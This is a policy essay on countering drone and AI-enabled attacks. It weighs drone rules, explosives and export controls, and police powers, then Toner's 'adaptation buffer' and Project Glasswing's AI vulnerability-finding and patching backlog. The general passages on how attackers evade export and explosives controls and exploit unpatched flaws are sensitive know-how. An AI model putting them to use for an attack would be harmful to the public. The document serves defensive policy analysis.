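Most rules on civilian drones were written for air safety and work best on people who mean no harm. In the United States, owners must register drones over 250 grams, and most registered drones must broadcast an identity and location in flight. Paterson and Khalil report that the European Union made such remote identification mandatory for many drones in 2024, and that Japan requires it for drones over 100 grams.

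These rules help police trace a careless pilot near an airport. They would rarely stop an attacker directly, because an attacker can fly an unregistered drone that broadcasts nothing. Paterson and Khalil argue that identification is valuable because it makes the silent drone stand out. How well this works against criminals depends on how many honest people comply. Suppose that 100 drones fly near a stadium in a season and one is hostile. If 95 of the 99 harmless ones broadcast, the police have five unidentified drones to investigate, but if only 50 broadcast, the police have 50 to investigate.

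Finding the pilot of a silent drone is still hard. In 2024, when American regulators began full enforcement, people reported some 350 drone intrusions at 100 military installations in the United States, and investigators could not identify the operators after weeks of work.

The financial cost to lawful users is fairly small. Owners of older drones have to fit a transmitter or fly at approved sites. Privacy is a more serious complaint, because the American signal usually gives the pilot's position as well as the drone's, and anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can read it.

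### Built-in flight limits

Geofencing is software that keeps a drone out of places such as airports and prisons. Paterson and Khalil write that European, British, American and Japanese rules all mandate it, but at least two of these require less. The EU requires many consumer drones to warn the pilot about restricted airspace but not to stay out of it, and the American identification rule requires drones only to broadcast their identity.

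The hard limits came mostly from the Chinese manufacturer DJI, which has about 70% of the world's consumer drone market. In November 2025 it announced that it would remove them worldwide and rely on warnings. Hard limits stop people who don't know the rules or are tempted to ignore them, but a determined attacker can disable them or build a drone without them. Hard limits also stop authorised pilots, such as a rescue crew near an airport, until somebody unlocks the drone.

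DJI could drop the limits because it had adopted them voluntarily. Paterson and Khalil want governments to make working safety features a condition of sale, and customs officers to treat drones without them as contraband. They think this would work only if the large markets agreed on one standard, since manufacturers otherwise design for the most permissive country. Even then, the rule would not cover a drone assembled at home with a free autopilot.

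Russell's list of measures for manufacturers also includes hardware kill switches and "know-your-customer" checks, in which the seller finds out who is buying and why. A kill switch could ground a hijacked fleet, but whoever got control of it could also ground a fire service's drones. Customer checks better address Russell's worry about very large swarms. A shop could question a stranger who orders 5,000 drones without questioning a family that buys one. A company that stages drone displays would have to explain itself, which seems a tolerable burden. But a patient buyer can spread the orders over many sellers, so the checks would need shared records, which would somewhat reduce every customer's privacy.

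### Rules on explosives

A drone bomb needs an explosive whether a pilot or a program steers it, so rules on explosives don't depend on how good the software is. Buyers of explosives in the United States need a federal licence or permit, and the authorities check their backgrounds. Since 2021, EU law has barred shops from selling the public certain chemicals above set concentrations. Sellers, including online marketplaces, must report suspicious orders within 24 hours.

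These rules stop many people who have a motive but no contacts, and give police a chance to learn of a plot early. In the Australian case of November 2025, police found 20 kilograms of explosive material as well as the drone. Attackers can get around the rules by stealing explosives or using products that the law doesn't cover. The rules are weakest near a war, where armies leave munitions behind.

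Controls on explosives inconvenience some lawful users. Quarries and demolition firms need licences and secure stores, and gardeners and hobby chemists in Europe can no longer buy some strong chemical products. But few private citizens need explosives, so governments can restrict them tightly without much protest. Electric motors and cameras would be harder to restrict because so many people use them. Of the physical controls, restricting explosives is probably the most effective against small home-made weapons.

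### Powers for the police

In many countries, the police could not legally bring down a drone until recently, because the law treated it as an aircraft. Britain restricted drone flights around sensitive sites and, in 2021, expanded police powers over drones, which had disrupted Gatwick Airport in 2018. In the United States, only a few federal departments could take down a threatening drone until December 2025, when the Safer Skies Act extended the authority to state and local police at certain sites. Germany has been preparing to let its armed forces act against drones over important infrastructure at home.

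Such powers work well against a nearby pilot or a drone that depends on a radio link, but less well against a drone that flies its own route, which has no link to jam and may have no pilot within reach. Police can still shoot it down or catch it if they notice it in time and have the equipment.

Officers may mistakenly bring down a lawful user's harmless drone, and a falling drone can injure people below. Jamming can also interrupt phones and emergency radio. Australia therefore bans even possessing jammers, with narrow exemptions, which limits what its police can do. Giving officers the legal power to act is easier than training them to use it over a crowd, which takes money and practice.

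### Export controls, and why parts leak

Countries that make drones also control their export. Since September 2024, China, the largest producer, has required export licences for certain advanced drone parts, including some infrared cameras. It also forbids exporters to sell any civilian drone abroad if they know the buyer wants it for terrorism or military use. The United States and most European countries require licences to export drones that can fly for an hour or more, under a list that some forty countries maintain together. Many consumer models cannot fly that long.

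These rules make it harder for a known army or arms dealer to order openly from a manufacturer, but they have not kept parts out of wars. Russia and Ukraine have each built millions of small drones, largely with Chinese components. Investigators who took apart Russian missiles and drones found hundreds of kinds of Western electronics, despite sanctions. Buyers usually evade the controls by buying through middlemen in third countries, while honest exporters and their customers face paperwork and delays.

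Parts get past export controls more because they have many civilian uses than because enforcement is lax. Small motors, cameras and general-purpose chips go into toys, phones and farm machines as well as drones, so a customs officer can't tell from the part what it is for. The manufacturer sells to a distributor, who sells to another, and each company knows only its own customer. Many of the Western parts in Russian weapons needed no licence when the manufacturer sold them.

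The size of the motor market makes suspicious purchases harder to find. A swarm of 10,000 four-rotor drones needs 40,000 motors. If factories sell 100 million similar motors a year, the swarm would take 0.04% of the supply. If those sales come in a million orders and a very good screening system wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, investigators would face about 10,000 false alarms while looking for a handful of real cases. The same error rate would produce only a few false alarms for a chemical that a few hundred companies buy.

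Russia also has intelligence services and front companies that a terrorist cell lacks, so its success doesn't show that a cell could obtain 40,000 motors unnoticed. But a cell that wants three drones needs only twelve motors, and nobody enforcing export rules will notice a purchase that small. Component controls are therefore more promising against large swarms than against small attacks.

Controls aimed at one supplier may do nothing to reduce the danger. In December 2025, American regulators put DJI on a list that bars sales of its new products in the United States. The restriction addresses concerns about Chinese technology, but an attacker can buy another brand or an older DJI model. Police and rescue services that rely on DJI's drones bear much of the burden.

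Some drone parts never cross a border because people print them at home. Britain and Australia have made it a crime to possess the digital plans for printed guns, but Paterson and Khalil advise against similarly broad rules for drones because most printed drone parts are harmless. They propose a shared database of prohibited designs, which file-sharing sites and printer manufacturers could use to block copies. Thingiverse, the largest site for printable designs, already scans uploads for weapons. Such a filter can stop a beginner who needs a finished design, but it would do little against someone who can draw a new one.

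Weapon parts with few other uses would be easier to control. Russell expected in 2022 that lethal drones a few centimetres across would need special-purpose chips with the AI built in, because general-purpose processors used too much power. Only a small number of factories can make advanced chips, so governments could monitor orders for these chips roughly as they monitor the ingredients of nerve agents. This approach would stop working once toy and phone makers wanted the same chips.

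## Can defenders prepare before a capability spreads?

Controls on models and parts can at best delay the spread of a dangerous capability, and how much the delay helps depends on what defenders do in that time.

The policy researcher Helen Toner set out this view in detail in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was answering a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI away from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner agrees with them that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society cannot reliably stop them. She disagrees about the remedy because of how costs change.

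A government can watch the few companies that can afford to train the best models, because the cost of doing so keeps rising. But a terrorist needs only a fixed level of ability, and the cost of reaching any such level falls quickly. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Eventually, the traces in the soil of a large plot of land would be enough, and inspectors would have to watch every landowner. Controls on AI misuse would similarly become more invasive and less effective each year.

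She proposes treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Short delays in releasing open models and better forecasts of coming abilities both lengthen the buffer. For hacking, her suggestions include training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, they include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and investing in broad vaccines. She offers these as sketches and says she is not an expert in either field.

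*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and others, sorts protective measures by when they work. Some make a harmful use less likely, some defend against it while it is happening, and others repair the damage afterwards. Repair measures are easy to overlook in arguments about who can download AI tools.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want resilience to become central to managing AI's risks. The article announces a new research organisation and is more a programme than a set of findings. They also argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. That may be reassuring about some dangers, but slow organisational change also delays defenders. A criminal can use ARTEX without the budget,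 testing and approval that a hospital needs before it changes its software.

A Lawfare article goes further than Toner and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on tightening cybersecurity. But even if bad actors will eventually get these models, delaying them can still be worthwhile if defenders use the extra months well.

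Adaptation also assumes that society can survive the attacks that get through. This is reasonable for most hacking, but a single biological attack might kill millions, so even a short period without defences could be too long. Toner doesn't claim that her approach would prevent this, only that it is a better bet than trying to restrict access forever. She is pessimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years.

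### How long are defenders exposed?

Start the clock when a closed model first reaches a dangerous level of hacking ability. Defenders need time to get access to the model, to find flaws in their software with it, and to install the fixes. Meanwhile, an open model with the same ability arrives after the capability lag. So

time exposed = time to gain access + time to find flaws + time to install fixes − capability lag

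or zero if the result is negative. Suppose the first three take 0, 2 and 4 months and the lag is 5 months. Defenders finish after six months, so they are exposed for one. The table shows what happens when one of the terms changes, with all times in months.

| Change to the example | Access | Finding | Installing | Lag | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| The defender waits for access | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
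| Fixes reach users a month sooner | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| The open model comes out two weeks later | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Nobody installs the fix | 0 | 2 | No limit | 5 | No limit |

Early access can save defenders at most the time they would have spent waiting for the capability. AI has already made finding flaws fast, so policy can shorten installation the most. Installation here covers everything from checking that a flaw is real to getting a tested fix onto every machine.

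The lag is also uncertain. In July, AISI estimated that defenders have four to seven months to prepare. The defender in the example would be exposed for two months if the lag were four months, but not if it were seven, so it makes sense to plan for four.

The formula treats the three times as separate, but finding flaws faster can make each one wait longer for a fix. If a project can fix 10 flaws a month and AI finds 30 a month, 100 flaws will be waiting after five months, which is ten months of work.

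### What Project Glasswing fixed before GLM-5.3 arrived

The clearest test of this approach so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. The company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing gave defenders a head start before malicious actors had similarly capable models. The head start lasted almost five months, until Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August.

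The partners did not have to wait, and they found flaws within weeks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, they had already found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Companies like Mozilla can pay staff to fix their own code, but volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and progress there was slower. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and by 22 May had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. These were early figures, since a patch took two weeks on average and maintainers normally had 90 days. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

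Three months later, most of the work was still undone. *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that outside reviewers had confirmed 4,576 of Anthropic's open-source findings as valid by 26 August. Early in September, Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 findings as patched. Even if all 421 were among the confirmed findings, more than nine in ten of the confirmed findings had no known fix when attackers got GLM-5.3. Of all the findings, most were unchecked and fewer than a tenth had reached a maintainer.

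These figures overstate the danger in one way, because a valid finding may be trivial. Claude rated 91.5% of one set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that highly. The figures also leave out much of what Glasswing achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article from a German technology site, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and fix flaws in their own products without the dashboard showing it.

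Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since early September. The count of fixes is misleading because it comes from a ledger in which Anthropic had marked 217 findings as fixed, while the dashboard counted 629 with a patch available, about 200 more than in September. Patching was still slow, since Anthropic had by then reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects and only about one in eight had a patch.

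VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that people had exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but a successful defensive programme would also produce a low number, because developers often publish a flaw's catalogue entry along with its fix.

The security expert Bruce Schneier has a more basic objection. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic withheld the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models they already had, and the defenders' head start was shorter than it looks. AISI did measure a large jump in hacking ability that spring, but hacking involves building attacks as well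 as finding flaws, so its result doesn't refute him.

Public evidence only weakly supports the idea that GLM-5.3 did little visible damage at first because defenders had already fixed the flaws it would have found. That explanation depends mostly on the partners' own fixes, which outsiders cannot count.

### Getting fixes out faster

Bug reports that someone has already checked save maintainers a lot of time. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. KIberblick runs a small, similar service and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. KIberblick has an interest in the comparison, and 15 projects are far easier to look after than 680.

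Anthropic has partly moved in the opposite direction. In October it opened a scanner that sends findings directly to projects that sign up, often without a human check. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports that VulnCheck counted. They rejected 19 as not security flaws and rated the other six low in severity. Unchecked findings reach maintainers sooner, but maintainers then have to check them.

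Shorter disclosure deadlines are another way to get flaws fixed faster. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that, from January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before Anthropic publishes it, and 45 days for other flaws. The old limit was based on the assumption that a flaw would stay private for months, but different models increasingly find the same flaws. Anthropic's ledger seems to confirm this. It listed two duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 two months later, though better record-keeping could account for part of the increase.

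In the exposure formula, the new deadline could save two months, but only if maintainers can keep up, and it doesn't give overloaded volunteers more time to work. If they miss it, attackers learn about a flaw that has no fix, and the capability lag no longer protects anyone from that flaw. The deadline may matter less than Anthropic's promises to supply a patch or workaround with its reports where possible and to agree on a sustainable pace before sending a project many findings.

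A patch must then reach the people who use the software. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) introduces research on fixes that developers have made in a project's main code but not in its released versions. These gaps used to be hard to find but are now easy to find, including for attackers. A flaw counted as patched on Anthropic's dashboard may therefore remain unfixed on users' machines. Because a published fix can reveal the flaw, as in the Firefox experiment, Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to release them.

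When developers fix flaws faster, they also create more work for their customers. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects its own patch counts to keep growing. A company that tests every patch before installing it could fall further behind as its suppliers speed up.

### Equipment that nobody updates

If nobody ever installs the fix, a longer delay before a capability spreads only postpones the exposure. Many factory controllers, medical scanners and cheap cameras are never patched. The manufacturer may have closed or stopped supporting the product, or the owner may be unable to switch it off for long enough to update it.

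Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, which would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. The library's developers have patched it. But an old device gets the new version only if its manufacturer prepares an update and its owner installs it. The published fix doesn't protect owners who never install the update, and it helps attackers target them.

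Even equipment that people can update often stays vulnerable for a long time. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, two months after Microsoft had published a fix for the Windows flaw that the attack exploited. In June, the NotPetya attack spread partly through the same flaw, even though WannaCry had made it widely known.

Anthropic accepts that developers can't always fix flaws in critical infrastructure within 30 or 45 days, and says it will agree on a timetable with the vendor in such cases. Until a fix arrives, the owner can disconnect the equipment from the internet, restrict which other machines can reach it and keep logs that would show an intrusion. These measures are long-standing advice and don't depend on any particular patch. A few months' warning is enough time to do much of this work, though probably not to replace a hospital's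 scanners.

### Small organisations

A dental practice or a village council would never have been a Glasswing partner, but it benefits indirectly if its suppliers are partners and their updates install automatically. Browsers, phones and online office software mostly update this way, so a small organisation that uses little else may be better protected than a large company with hundreds of programs of its own.

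Direct access to the best models would help small organisations less than it helps Mozilla, since most have nobody to run a scan or act on the results. Some small software projects do have a skilled maintainer but lack early access. The publication of GLM-5.3's weights gave them a capable model, but made it available to attackers at the same time, leaving them no head start. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities can also help defenders, and Lambert describes open models as "providing balance".

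The autumn attacks raise a harder problem for the adaptation argument. Many victims had far longer than five months to fix the familiar weaknesses that attackers used, so lack of warning was evidently not what stopped them. Another few months would probably change little for an organisation without the money or staff to act. Toner's proposal to educate and support infrastructure operators addresses this better than a longer buffer would, and visits from a paid technician may help more than a warning, but someone has to fund that support.

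She also worried that a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. ARTEX came close to this by making existing cheap models far more useful to attackers. Defenders watching only for the next strong open model would have missed it.

### Attacks on public places

A software fix costs about as much to write for ten users as for ten million, but physical protection has to be paid for at every site. As an invented example, if a country had 20,000 crowded places and it cost $200,000 to protect each one against small drones, the bill would be $4 billion before maintenance and staff, and an attacker could still choose the next street. A city faces the same difficulty at any realistic price.

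Physical defences can also fail because they have to let legitimate traffic through. After a man drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market in 2016, German cities put barriers around their markets. In December 2024 another man drove a car into the market in Magdeburg through a gap meant for emergency vehicles and killed six people. A defence against drones would also need exceptions, for example for rescue helicopters and news crews.

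Defenders have had more warning about drones than about hacking. In Toner's terms, the buffer has lasted the nine years since *Slaughterbots*, but cities have done little with it to protect ordinary streets. This may be reasonable, because a mayor who spends millions defending against an attack that may never come has less to spend on dangers that are certain.

Measures that work against many kinds of harm are easier to justify. Hospitals that can treat many wounded people at once, police and stewards who have practised an evacuation, and bystanders who can stop heavy bleeding save lives whether the weapon is a drone, a car or a gun. Toner's stockpiles and disease monitoring would also help in a natural epidemic. Most of these measures limit the damage after an attack has started, so they can't replace controls on explosives or police work that prevents attacks.
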